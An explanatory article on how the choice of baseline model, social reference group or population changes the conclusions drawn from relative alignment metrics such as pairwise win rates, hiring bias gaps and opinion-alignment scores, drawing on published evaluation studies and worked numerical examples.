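# How the choice of comparison group changes conclusions in relative alignment metrics

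## What a relative alignment score compares

Alignment evaluation tests whether AI systems, today mostly large language models, behave as people want them to. Testers look at whether a model's answers are useful and accurate, whether it treats people of different backgrounds alike, and whose opinions its answers resemble. Some tests produce a number that stands alone, such as the share of questions a model got right. Many produce a comparison, for example that the model scored higher than another model, favoured one group of job applicants over another, or gave answers closer to Swedish opinion than to Bulgarian opinion. A score of this kind is relative because it depends on both the tested model and the comparison group, which is whatever the tester compared the model with: another model, a pool of models, a social group or a human population.

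So a relative score can change while the model stays exactly as it was. Most such scores belong to one of three families.

### Win rates, bias gaps and closeness to a population

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model wins. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, showed 149 practising US physicians pairs of answers to medical questions without revealing which system wrote which. The systems were OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, and three general-purpose models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On accuracy, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 to OpenEvidence in 14.7%. The other 40% or so were ties. (The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, which may have helped it. On an outside question set its lead shrank but held.)

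The judge is the person or model that decides which of two answers is better. Here the judge was a physician; in many benchmarks it is another language model. Feng and colleagues gave no credit for a tie. It is more common to count a tie as half a win, as *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) does. Counting ties this way raises OpenEvidence's 45% to 65%.

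A bias gap is the score for one social group minus the score for another. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had fourteen models play a hiring manager. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except that one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one, and answered yes or no to a callback. The gap is the callback rate for White names minus the rate for Black names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, had a gap of +2.12 percentage points. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct favoured Black names most, with a gap of −3.01 points.

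The third family measures how close a model's opinions are to those of some human population. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten models questions from the European Social Survey and compared their answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. For each person and question, they divided the distance between the two answers by the number of answer options and subtracted the result from 1. If a person picks 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the model picks 4, the score is 1 − 3/11, or about 0.73. A group's alignment score, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the average of these scores over questions and then over the people in the group. Across the ten models, Swedes scored 0.0896 higher than Bulgarians, the largest difference between any two countries.

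### The four parts of a score

Each of these three measurements has the same four parts: a raw score, a comparison group, a normalization (any rescaling of the raw numbers) and an aggregation that combines many results into one.

| Part | Feng and colleagues | Gao and colleagues | Wightman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | A physician's preference between two answers | Yes or no to a callback | Distance between the model's answer and a person's |
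| Comparison group | The rival system | Candidates with Black-coded names | Another group, or the whole sample |
| Normalization | Division by all comparisons, ties included | Division by the number of profiles per group | Division by the number of answer options |
| Aggregation | Total over questions and physicians | Difference between two average rates | Mean over questions, people and models |

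Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, found a similar structure in bias metrics. They reviewed 146 papers, found 26 metrics that met their criteria, and could rewrite 22 of them using a scoring function, a comparison function, a normalizing factor and, where needed, a "background" to compare each group against. They showed that much of the disagreement between published metrics comes from different choices of these parameters.

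Each part can change the headline figure by itself. For example, changing only the normalization gives three different win rates from the same physicians' votes on OpenEvidence against GPT-5.5: 45% if ties count as nothing, 65% if they count as half a win, and 75% if they are excluded.

Combining group results into a single score can hide which groups a system favours. *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024) defines a "relative bias rate" as the variance of the rates at which a system favours each group. The comparison group is therefore the average of all the groups. Because variance squares each deviation from that average, the score is the same whichever groups the system favours. Czarnowska and colleagues recommend keeping the separate group results when it matters how much each group contributes to the score.

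A gap also doesn't show the level of the raw scores. In the hiring test, GPT-oss-120b called back 13% of candidates and GPT-5.4-mini called back 78%, so an applicant's chances differed greatly between the two. Yet their race gaps were nearly the same, at −0.16 and −0.14 points, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

### Changes of size, rank and sign

Swapping the comparison group can do three things to a result. It can change the size, so that an advantage grows or shrinks. It can produce a rank flip, a change in the order of the tested models. Or it can produce a sign flip, where the result now favours the other side. An invented example shows all of them at once. Suppose two models screen applicants from groups A, B and C, with these callback rates:

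| | A | B | C | Gap A − B | Gap A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 44% | 52% | +6 | −2 |
| Model Y | 50% | 47% | 45% | +3 | +5 |

Changing the comparison group from B to C produces a rank flip, because the model with the larger gap changes from X to Y. It also produces a sign flip for model X, which goes from favouring A to disfavouring it, while model Y's gap changes only in size.

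Gao and colleagues found the "sign reversal" they report by changing the model while keeping the two groups fixed. The sign flip described above can occur without any change to the model, so it is easy to mistake for a finding about the model's behaviour.

The choice of comparison model affects win rates in the same ways. OpenEvidence's accuracy win rate was 45.0% against GPT-5.5 but 38.1% against Claude Opus 4.8, although the two confidence intervals overlap with this many votes. Claude came out ahead of GPT-5.5 and behind OpenEvidence, so a report that compares Claude with only one of them could present it as either a winner or a loser.

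### Why gaps add up

Group gaps obey a simple rule. If A, B and C stand for one model's scores on three groups, then

(A − B) + (B − C) = A − C.

Because the middle term cancels, a reader who has every per-group score, or every group's distance from some common point, can switch to a different reference by subtraction.

The survey study by Wightman and colleagues reports each group's deviation from the mean of the whole sample, so any two groups can be compared by subtraction. Muslims have the lowest score of any socio-demographic group, at −0.035. Protestants score 0.051 higher, which puts them at about +0.016, so their advantage is about three times as large when measured from Muslims as when measured from the population. People who do not feel part of their country's ethnic majority score −0.01, which means the models are further than average from their views but still 0.025 better aligned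 with them than with Muslims. Subtraction still works when scores are averaged over ten models, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. It does not work for squared or absolute deviations, and ratios need a different rule.

A reader who has only one gap cannot work out how a model treats groups outside that comparison. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points and overall callback rate of 91% imply rates of roughly 92% for White names and 90% for Black names. These figures don't show how the model would have treated Hispanic or Asian names, because Gao and colleagues tested only two groups. The same limitation would apply if they had tested four groups but published only one difference.

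Additivity also explains the rank flip in the invented example. The difference between two models' gaps splits like this:

[X(A − C) − Y(A − C)] = [X(A − B) − Y(A − B)] + [X(B − C) − Y(B − C)].

With the numbers from the table, −7 = 3 + (−10). The last bracket is how much the gap between B and C differs between the two models. If the gap is the same in both models, the bracket is zero and the order doesn't change. The order flips when the bracket has the opposite sign to the original difference and is larger in absolute value.

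Real models do disagree in this way. In the survey study, nine of the ten models gave answers closer to women's than to men's, but Claude Opus 4.7 was very slightly closer to men's. For the youngest and oldest respondents, the models differed so much that the authors say a person's comparative alignment will depend mainly on which model they use. The hiring data show a starker disagreement, although there both groups in the comparison change, not just one. On race, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a gap of −3.01 points and Claude 3 Haiku an insignificant −0.35. On gender, Llama's gap was −0.84 and Claude 3 Haiku's was −5.80, in favour of women. Which of the two is the more biased screener therefore depends on which groups are compared.

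### Why win rates need a common scale

A win rate belongs to a pair of models. Neither model has a score of its own from which to subtract the other's, so there is nothing to cancel when the rival changes. To get a number for each model, evaluators usually fit the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns every model i a strength s_i and sets

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(s_j − s_i)).

Bradley–Terry scores are the model strengths that make the observed votes most probable. Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. A lead of 1 gives the stronger model a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. OpenEvidence's 65% win rate against GPT-5.5, counting ties as half wins, corresponds to a lead of about 0.63.

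The formula uses only the differences between strengths. Adding 5 to every strength changes no prediction, so the zero point is a convention that the evaluator has to choose. Artificial Analysis publishes ratings of this general type on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000 on one knowledge-work benchmark and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 1600 on another. A rating of 1300 is therefore above the fixed model on the first benchmark and below it on the second.

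Whether such strengths describe the votes is a separate matter, and it has an exact test. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, write X_ij for the measured preference between items i and j, with X_ji = −X_ij. When every pair has met, the preferences come from one score per item exactly when

X_ij + X_jk + X_ki = 0

for every three items. This is the additivity of gaps again. For group gaps it holds automatically, because the per-group scores came first. For win rates it is an empirical claim that may be false. In the Bradley–Terry case X is the logarithm of the odds of winning. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 in each case, so A ought to beat C with odds of 2.25, or 69% of the time. Suppose the judges give A only 55% against C. The order A, B, C still stands, but no set of three strengths reproduces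 all three results.

Judges can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which breaks transitivity and can't be represented on a single scale. Jiang and colleagues point out that such cycles aren't necessarily noise, because one person weighing several criteria can produce them. They recommend publishing the inconsistency that a ranking doesn't explain alongside it, as a "certificate of reliability". Without evidence that a single scale fits, a win rate against one rival can't be used to calculate the win rate against another.

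### Does bias need a reference?

In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) define social bias as the divergence of observed associations from reference associations. The reference might be an ideal of equal association, the actual make-up of the workforce, or the model's own training data. To show why a reference is needed, they imagine a translation model that exactly reproduces the properties of its training data. The model is not biased relative to that data, but it may well be biased relative to some picture of society if the data were skewed. They conclude that whether the model is biased has no answer until someone names a reference.

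The procedure measures how strongly a concept is associated with each group, rescales those strengths into shares that sum to one, and adds up the absolute differences from the reference shares. Suppose a body of text links "scientist" with men three times as often as with women, so the shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The bias is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 if the reference is an equal split, and zero if the reference is a profession that is 75% male. If the profession is 90% male, the bias is 0.3, and women are over-represented relative to the reference. Many earlier metrics subtract one group's association from the other's, which amounts to using an equal split as the reference without stating it.

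Bommasani and Liang also applied the idea to GPT-2, an early language model, comparing its training data, its internal representations and the text it generated. In one case, the generated text differed from the representations by −0.166 and from the training data by +0.010. Whether generation had reduced the association or barely changed it therefore depended on which of the two they compared the same text with.

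Later work extends the argument to using models as references. *Relative Bias* (2025) measures how far a model departs from a set of other models, using their consensus in place of the truth, rather than asking whether the model is inherently biased. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) likewise reports a shift from a chosen reference model. *Relative Bias* concedes that its method supports no claim where the models do not deviate from one another. The method would therefore not detect a prejudice that all the models share.

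That is the main reason to want an absolute standard. In *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) ask designers of bias measures whether a metric can ever imply "an absolute absence of bias". Gao and colleagues in effect treat zero as the right answer for their test, since a screener that favours either group "fails the basic requirement of equal treatment". Bommasani and Liang could reply that equal treatment is itself a reference, which is logically correct, but there is far less room to choose a different reference here than in the "scientist" example. The two profiles differ only in the name, and the norm of equal treatment existed before anyone ran the test.

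An absolute standard exists where a rule or fact settles the result without reference to any other model or population. For example, tests determine whether code works as required. In one workflow benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs, a model scores zero on a task if it breaks any of a list of prohibitions, regardless of how other models perform. No comparable fact settles whose views on income inequality a model should share, or which of two sound medical answers is more useful. Evaluators can write a rubric for such questions, but Feng and colleagues object that a rubric presupposes what makes an answer good, and they prefer to have specialists compare answers.

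Relative scores are also practical because they can stay useful as models improve. *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, scores models by win rate against human experts and notes that increasingly strong models could later replace the experts as the baseline. A 50% win rate would describe quite different abilities before and after such a change. Even pass-or-fail results can be turned into relative scores. For its main knowledge-work benchmark, Artificial Analysis converts the share of rubric checks a model passes into simulated head-to-head matches and uses the outcome in the model's rating.

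## The baseline model in win-rate benchmarks

Comparing every model with every other soon requires many comparisons, since 20 models make 190 pairs and 100 models make 4,950. Many benchmarks therefore compare all models with a single baseline model, sometimes called the anchor or reference model, and rank them by how often they beat it. The method assumes that a different baseline would produce the same order. Whether this is true depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how consistent the judge is.

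### From prompts to a ranking

AlpacaEval, a well-known win-rate benchmark, uses 805 instructions that resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. In the procedure described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the tested model and the baseline both answer every instruction. A judge, GPT-4 Turbo, receives each pair of answers in random order and estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. A baseline compared with itself gets exactly 50%, and swapping the two models turns a win rate of 30% into 70%.

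Arena-Hard uses harder prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers from two anonymous models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presents the original version, which has 500 prompts. The judge works out its own answer before rating its preference on a five-point scale. It sees each pair of answers in both orders, because language models tend to favour an answer for its position. That makes 1,000 judgments per model. Li and colleagues fit Bradley–Terry scores to these judgments, resample the judgments to get confidence intervals, and rank the models by win rate against the baseline.

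The Bradley–Terry step can't serve as a safeguard here. Because every comparison involves the baseline, a model's fitted strength is just the log-odds of its own win rate. The additivity test from the previous section requires three models that have all been compared with one another, and this design never includes those comparisons. The scores would therefore fit perfectly even if the judge's preferences were badly inconsistent.

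A fixed baseline has advantages, though. Testing a model on Arena-Hard cost about $20 in 2024. Dubois and colleagues point out that a published AlpacaEval score doesn't change when somebody adds a new model to the leaderboard.

The baseline's style also affects win rates. GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline on AlpacaEval, wrote answers about 50% longer than the original GPT-4's, and judges tend to prefer long answers. Dubois and colleagues therefore estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long. This raises GPT-4's win rate from 23.6% to 38.1%. The correction would have been smaller if the baseline had written shorter answers.

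### Which baselines the versions have used

| Benchmark | Baseline model |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 1 | text-davinci-003 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo (the November 2023 preview) |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | GPT-4-0314 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | o3-mini, on indirect evidence |

AlpacaEval's *alpaca eval* package page gives the first two baselines, and LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* documentation gives the third. The evidence for the last, o3-mini in Arena-Hard 2.0, is weaker. NVIDIA's evaluation toolkit NeMo Skills has o3-mini settings for that version, and Wizwand's results compilation, *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2*, lists o3-mini at exactly 50, the score a baseline gets by definition.

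Changing the baseline model in AlpacaEval lowered win rates sharply. GPT-4 won 95.3% of comparisons in version 1 and 23.6% in version 2.0, while Vicuna-13B, a small open model, fell from 70.4% to 5.8%. The judge changed at the same time, so the baseline doesn't account for the whole drop, but the drop isn't evidence that either model got worse.

Old baselines also remain in use. In 2026, the documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, still listed GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline for AlpacaEval (EvalScope's *alpaca eval* page) and GPT-4-0314 as the baseline for Arena-Hard (EvalScope's *arena hard* page). By November 2024, the best model on the Arena-Hard leaderboard, o1-mini, was already beating GPT-4-0314 92% of the time.

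### When the baseline cannot change the order

Suppose that all models lie on one Bradley–Terry scale. Model i's chance of beating baseline b then depends only on the difference between their scores, s_i − s_b, and rises with it. If s_A is greater than s_B, then s_A − s_b is greater than s_B − s_b for every baseline, so the choice of baseline doesn't change which model has the higher true win rate.

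The gaps are not. Take A with strength 1 and B with strength 0.5:

| Baseline strength | A's win rate | B's win rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 62% | 11 points |
| 3 | 12% | 8% | 4 points |

A reader who sees only the second row might conclude that the two models are nearly equal.

Chance can also reverse a small gap more easily. With 500 independent prompts, and assuming the two models' results are independent, the probability that the sample puts A and B in the wrong order is about one in 9,000 against the first baseline and about one in 100 against the second. A baseline that is far too weak also produces a small gap that chance can easily reverse. Models with strengths 4 and 5 beat a baseline of strength 0 in 98.2% and 99.3% of comparisons, so on 500 prompts they lose about nine and three times, respectively. A 2026 model compared with GPT-4-0314 is likely to be in roughly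 this position.

So even in the ideal case, "the baseline doesn't matter" is true only of the order that an unlimited number of prompts would reveal.

### Rank flips without a cycle

Real judges need not fit a single scale, and it takes surprisingly little to make the order depend on the baseline. Suppose A beats B in 55% of comparisons, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 65%. There is no cycle: A is better than B, and both are better than C. Yet the three possible baselines give these leaderboards:

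| Baseline | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A, 50% | B, 45% | C, 40% |
| B | A, 55% | B, 50% | C, 35% |
| C | B, 65% | A, 60% | C, 50% |

With C as the baseline, B comes out ahead of A, although A wins when the two meet.

Avoiding cycles requires only that A beat C more than half the time. The order stays the same under every baseline only if A beats C at least as often as A beats B, and at least as often as B beats C. Mathematical psychologists call this stricter condition strong stochastic transitivity. It fails here because 60% is less than 65%.

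This can happen even when the judge isn't confused. Suppose a benchmark is half code and half creative writing. Model A has strength 4 on code and 0 on writing, model B has strength 2 on both, and the judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly on every prompt.

| Opponent | A on code | A on writing | A overall | B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with strength 0 on both | 98% | 50% | 74% | 88% |
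| Baseline with strength 4 on both | 50% | 2% | 26% | 12% |

B has a much higher win rate than A against the weak baseline and a much lower one against the strong baseline. When A and B are compared directly, they tie at 50%. Avoiding bad answers helps more against a weak baseline, and producing some excellent answers helps more against a strong one. Which of these matters more depends on what the benchmark is for, but the choice of baseline decides it without discussion.

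The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval allows for this. With the length term removed, model m has a strength of θ_m + ψ_m γ_x on instruction x, where γ_x is the instruction's difficulty and ψ_m is how strongly the model responds to difficulty. Dubois and colleagues can use these strengths to predict the whole leaderboard for any other baseline. The prediction is useful, but it doesn't test transitivity, because it assumes one scale per instruction and uses only comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo.

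### How often judges are inconsistent

A real test requires comparing all the models with one another. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 20 models, the AlpacaEval instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. They had each judge compare every pair of answers twice in each order, then averaged the four results.

They measured inconsistency in two ways. One is the percentage of instructions on which the judge's three verdicts about three models contradict one another. A preference between 0.475 and 0.525 counts as a tie, and contradictions include cases such as A beating B, B beating C, and A only tying with C. (The appendix lists fourteen contradictory patterns, which is the right number, but two of those printed are perfectly consistent and look like misprints.)

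This percentage ignores how large a violation is. If the judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C, a preference of 0.49 for A over C counts as much as a preference of 0. The other measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, accounts for size. Log-odds add up on a Bradley–Terry scale, so the preferences for any two pairs predict the third. The deviation is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and observed preferences, averaged over the three pairs. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they match.

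Xu and colleagues chose one trio of models for each of four scenarios. The table shows the percentage of contradictory instructions, with and without the band that counts as a tie:

| Trio, from strongest to weakest | GPT-4 Turbo | Without tie band | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Without tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clear gaps | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Clear gap, then a narrow one | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
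| Narrow gap, then a clear one | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| Two narrow gaps | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

GPT-4 Turbo's judgments are least consistent when the models it compares are close in ability. An analysis of all 6,840 ordered trios of the 20 models shows the same pattern. GPT-3.5 Turbo's judgments are inconsistent in all four scenarios, with a soft deviation near 0.26, compared with 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4 Turbo.

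The columns without the tie band show, however, that most of the contradictions involve a near-tie. In the trio with two narrow gaps, 68 of the 805 instructions produce a contradiction with the band and only 23 without it. Removing the band also reduces GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from more than 20% to below 2%. Its choices depend so heavily on which answer comes first that averaging the two orders often leaves a preference near 0.5. This order dependence is a serious fault in a judge, but it is different from preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

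Xu and colleagues attribute the contradictions to position bias and to the judge's non-transitive reasoning when answers are of similar quality. The evidence for position bias is much stronger. In the closest trio, GPT-4 Turbo gave the same verdict in both orders on all three pairs for 217 instructions, and only one of the 68 contradictions came from that group. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order, raising the number of such instructions to 301, but contradictions also rose, to 153.

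The contradictions nearly disappear at the level of whole models. Xu and colleagues found no cycles in the average win rates among all 20 models. When they dropped the precautions and used a single judgment in a random order, one cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat.

Even with the precautions, smaller departures from a single scale remained. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Departures of this kind can change a ranking, as the example with 55%, 60% and 65% shows.

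### Rankings that move with the baseline

Xu and colleagues built 20 rankings, using each model as the baseline once. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20. On average, 61% of the models held the same position in a given pair of rankings.

The disagreement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because one swap between neighbours changes the position of two models. If eight of 20 models change position, the cause could be four such swaps, which would reverse only four of the 190 pairs. Kendall's τ measures this kind of difference better. It is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no relation. Four reversed pairs out of 190 give a τ of about 0.96.

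For a leaderboard that people use to pick the best of several similar models, a swap between neighbours can still matter. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, provide some concrete cases. (The lead author is a different Xu.) They examined WildBench, a benchmark of 1,024 prompts that scores each model against three baselines and averages the results. The table below gives the first model's score minus the second's, calculated from their breakdown:

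| Pair of models | Against GPT-4 Turbo | Against Claude 3 Haiku | Against Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash − Llama 3 70B | +7.15 | −2.91 | −5.71 |
| Yi-1.5-34B − Nemotron-4-340B | +3.75 | −4.10 | −2.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro − Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +3.07 | −1.86 | −2.20 |

In each row the first model leads against the strongest baseline and trails against both weaker ones. This matches the example with code and writing, where one model has higher peaks and the other has fewer failures. The data can't establish that this difference causes the reversals here, and some of the smaller gaps may be noise. But if WildBench had used a single baseline, the winner in all three rows would have depended on which one it used.

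The choice of baseline also affects rankings based on human votes. *The Progress Illusion* also re-ranks 64 models using 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, counting only the votes that involve one chosen baseline. When the baseline is one of the ten most common models in the data, agreement with the official ranking ranges from τ = 0.58 with Claude Instant 1 down to 0.40 with the GPT-4 Turbo preview that AlpacaEval uses as its baseline.

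Part of this disagreement must come from having too few votes. Each baseline has between 3,448 and 7,387 votes, at most about 117 per rival on average. That can't explain why the GPT-4 Turbo preview came last, though, because it had the most votes of any baseline. A better explanation, from *The Progress Illusion*, is that a baseline tends to rank models well if they are near its own level and poorly otherwise. The GPT-4 Turbo preview was the best of the ten at ordering the top quarter of models and among the worst at ordering the rest.

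### Why the strongest baseline did worst

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the choice of baseline on a larger scale. They had five judges each compare all 231 pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, which gave 866,250 judgments. For each judge, they computed a full ranking from all the pairs. They then took each model in turn as the baseline, ranked the models using only the comparisons with that baseline, and measured how well this ranking agreed with the full one.

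With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, at τ = 0.957, and the worst was o3, at 0.818. The ranking based on Gemma reversed five of the 231 model pairs, and the ranking based on o3 reversed 21. o3 was the strongest model in the set, but Llama 4 Maverick, a weak one, was nearly as bad a baseline, at 0.827. Agreement plotted against the baseline's rank forms an upside-down U, with the best baselines in the middle. The pattern is loose, since some mid-ranked models were also poor baselines, but o3 was the worst choice under all five judges.

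(These figures come from the table that lists every baseline for DeepSeek-V3. Another table in the same paper, which compares the judges, gives 0.983 and 0.844 as that judge's best and worst results. The two sets of figures also differ for the other judges, most of all for GPT-OSS 120B, whose worst result is 0.662 in one and 0.766 in the other.)

The effect also appears on AlpacaEval's instructions, where Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested 11 models. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B were the best baselines, at 0.964, and Falcon 40B, a weak model, was the worst, at 0.600. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the model family AlpacaEval's actual baseline comes from, was second worst, at 0.782.

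The reason is that lopsided comparisons with the baseline reveal little about how the other models compare with each other. o3 beat every rival on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so with o3 as the baseline, those prompts give almost no information about which of the other 21 models is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the baseline. A baseline's informativeness is the average share of such prompts over all pairs of models. It ranged from 45.5% for o3 to 61.1% for o3-mini, and it accounted for about 59% of the variation in how well the models worked as baselines. If Arena-Hard v2.0 does use o3-mini, it uses the most informative baseline tested.

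A mid-ranked baseline is best because it distinguishes the most pairs of models. Suppose each verdict is either a win or a loss and, on some prompt, the baseline beats k of 21 other models. Two of those models get different verdicts only if one lost to the baseline and the other beat it, so k(21 − k) of the 210 pairs are informative. That is 110 pairs (52%) when k = 10, 38 pairs (18%) when k = 19, and none when k = 21. The observed rates can exceed 52% because the judges also distinguish slight wins from clear ones.

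Low informativeness means that a benchmark needs more prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many it takes to have an 80% chance of detecting that one model is better than another, using a one-sided test at the 5% level:

| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total with the best baseline | Total with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
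| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

Arena-Hard v2.0, with 750 prompts, can detect a 60–40 split against any of these baselines, but it can't reliably detect a 55–45 split even against the best one. A test that uses the size of each win as well as its direction needs fewer prompts, but still about 930 for a baseline of average informativeness. This limit matters in practice because many of the improvements that developers report are small.

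*The Progress Illusion* reaches a similar conclusion using a different approach. Length-controlled AlpacaEval agrees well with Chatbot Arena over all pairs of models (τ = 0.869). But τ falls to 0.196 among pairs whose AlpacaEval scores differ by less than two points, about the size of improvement that recent papers report.

The two studies don't quite agree, though, on how to choose a baseline. *The Progress Illusion* re-ran AlpacaEval on 46 models with 20 different baselines and found no clear rule. Average agreement with human rankings was 0.745 for baselines from the top quarter of models, 0.752 and 0.742 for the middle two quarters, and 0.705 for the bottom quarter. The best single baseline was Yi-34B-Chat, from the second quarter, at 0.795, and the worst was ChatGLM2-6B, the weakest of the 20, at 0.673. These results fit the upside-down U for weak baselines but show no penalty for strong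 ones as a group. It seems safe to avoid a baseline that beats or loses to nearly every other model, but the evidence for fine distinctions among the rest is much weaker.

### Do the inconsistencies average out?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recognise that judges violate transitivity on individual prompts. They defend ranking models against a baseline by arguing that these violations largely cancel when a benchmark averages hundreds of verdicts, so the ranking is a "practical approximation of relative model quality".

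The evidence for this is good. Xu and colleagues found contradictions on individual instructions but no cycles among the averages. In the larger study, the 22 baselines under DeepSeek-V3 had an average τ of 0.901 with the full ranking, so a typical baseline reversed about 11 of the 231 pairs, which is an acceptable error for many purposes.

But averaging only cancels errors in different directions. The win rates of 55%, 60% and 65% in the earlier example are already averages, and more prompts would only confirm them. More prompts also wouldn't correct for a model being very good at code but mediocre at writing.

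The results for o3 suggest that something of this sort is going on. On a Bradley–Terry scale, an informative prompt is worth the same whatever the baseline. To see this, let p_A and p_B be the two models' win rates against the baseline, and treat their results as independent. The odds that A is the one that wins, given that only one of them does, are

p_A(1 − p_B) / [p_B(1 − p_A)] = e^(s_A − s_B),

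and the baseline's strength has dropped out. If lost information were o3's only defect, extra prompts would make up for it. With 750 prompts, o3 yields about 340 informative ones per pair of models, which is what an average baseline yields with 600. At 600 prompts, the average baseline under DeepSeek-V3 agreed with human rankings about as well as the full set of comparisons did. At 750, o3 was still far behind. This isn't proof, since the verdicts have more than two levels and results on the same prompt aren't independent. Still, it points to a real difference between the order that o3 produces and the order that other baselines produce.

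The defence therefore holds against cycles and against random contradictions. It doesn't show that any baseline will do.

### The baseline, the judge and human opinion

Researchers spend far more effort on choosing a judge than on choosing a baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the two choices matter about equally. When they used all pairs of models, the best judge, GPT-OSS 120B, had a τ of 0.514 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, and the worst, Qwen3 8B, had 0.333, a difference of 0.181 (misprinted in the paper as "1.81"). Switching from the worst to the best baseline changed agreement with the human ranking by between 0.181 and 0.305, depending on the judge. These figures come from the paper's judge comparison table.

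Comparing ranges somewhat exaggerates the baseline's effect, because the range over 22 baselines will usually be wider than the range over five judges. Standard deviations are a fairer measure. Agreement with humans had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.07 across baselines, depending on the judge, and the five judges' average agreement had a standard deviation of about 0.06. On this measure too, the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge.

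All of these correlations are low. A τ between 0.333 and 0.514 means that even a ranking built from a full set of pairwise comparisons puts roughly a quarter to a third of the pairs in the opposite order from human voters. By comparison, using a single baseline reversed only 2% to 9% of pairs relative to DeepSeek-V3's full ranking. A better baseline brings a ranking closer to the judge's full pairwise ranking, which may itself be wrong.

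A baseline can reproduce the judge's full ranking poorly and still match the human ranking well. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the full ranking had a τ of 0.495 with the human one, and six of the 22 single baselines had a higher τ. Qwen3 235B was among the worst baselines at reproducing the full ranking, at 0.844, but among the best at matching the human one, at 0.571. Don-Yehiya and colleagues treat the full ranking as the gold standard, but they acknowledge this weakness and report both comparisons. The upside-down U appears in both, and o3 comes last in both, which makes the advice against extreme baselines more credible than the ordering of the other baselines.

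Agreement was much higher in the earlier study by Xu and colleagues, where length-controlled AlpacaEval had a τ of 0.821 with Chatbot Arena. Their 20 models varied widely in ability, with AlpacaEval win rates from 5.8% to 57.5%. The 22 models in the later study came from the same period and were probably closer in ability, and automatic judges make their mistakes on close pairs. Chatbot Arena's voters also ask their own questions, so some disagreement would remain even with a perfect judge.

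### Choosing a baseline or doing without one

Don-Yehiya and colleagues turn their results into a decision tree, which starts from the purpose of the evaluation:

- If there is a natural baseline, use it. Someone who has modified a training method wants to know whether the new version beats the old one. The result supports no conclusion about any other pair.
- If there are no more than three models, compare every pair. Three models make three pairs, so this costs no more judgments than comparing each of them with an outside baseline.
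- If there are more models but only some comparisons matter, run those and report the win rates pair by pair, without a ranking.
- If the aim is to rank everyone, pick a baseline of middling strength, using existing leaderboards as a guide. Check its informativeness on a small sample before the full run, and publish that figure with the results.

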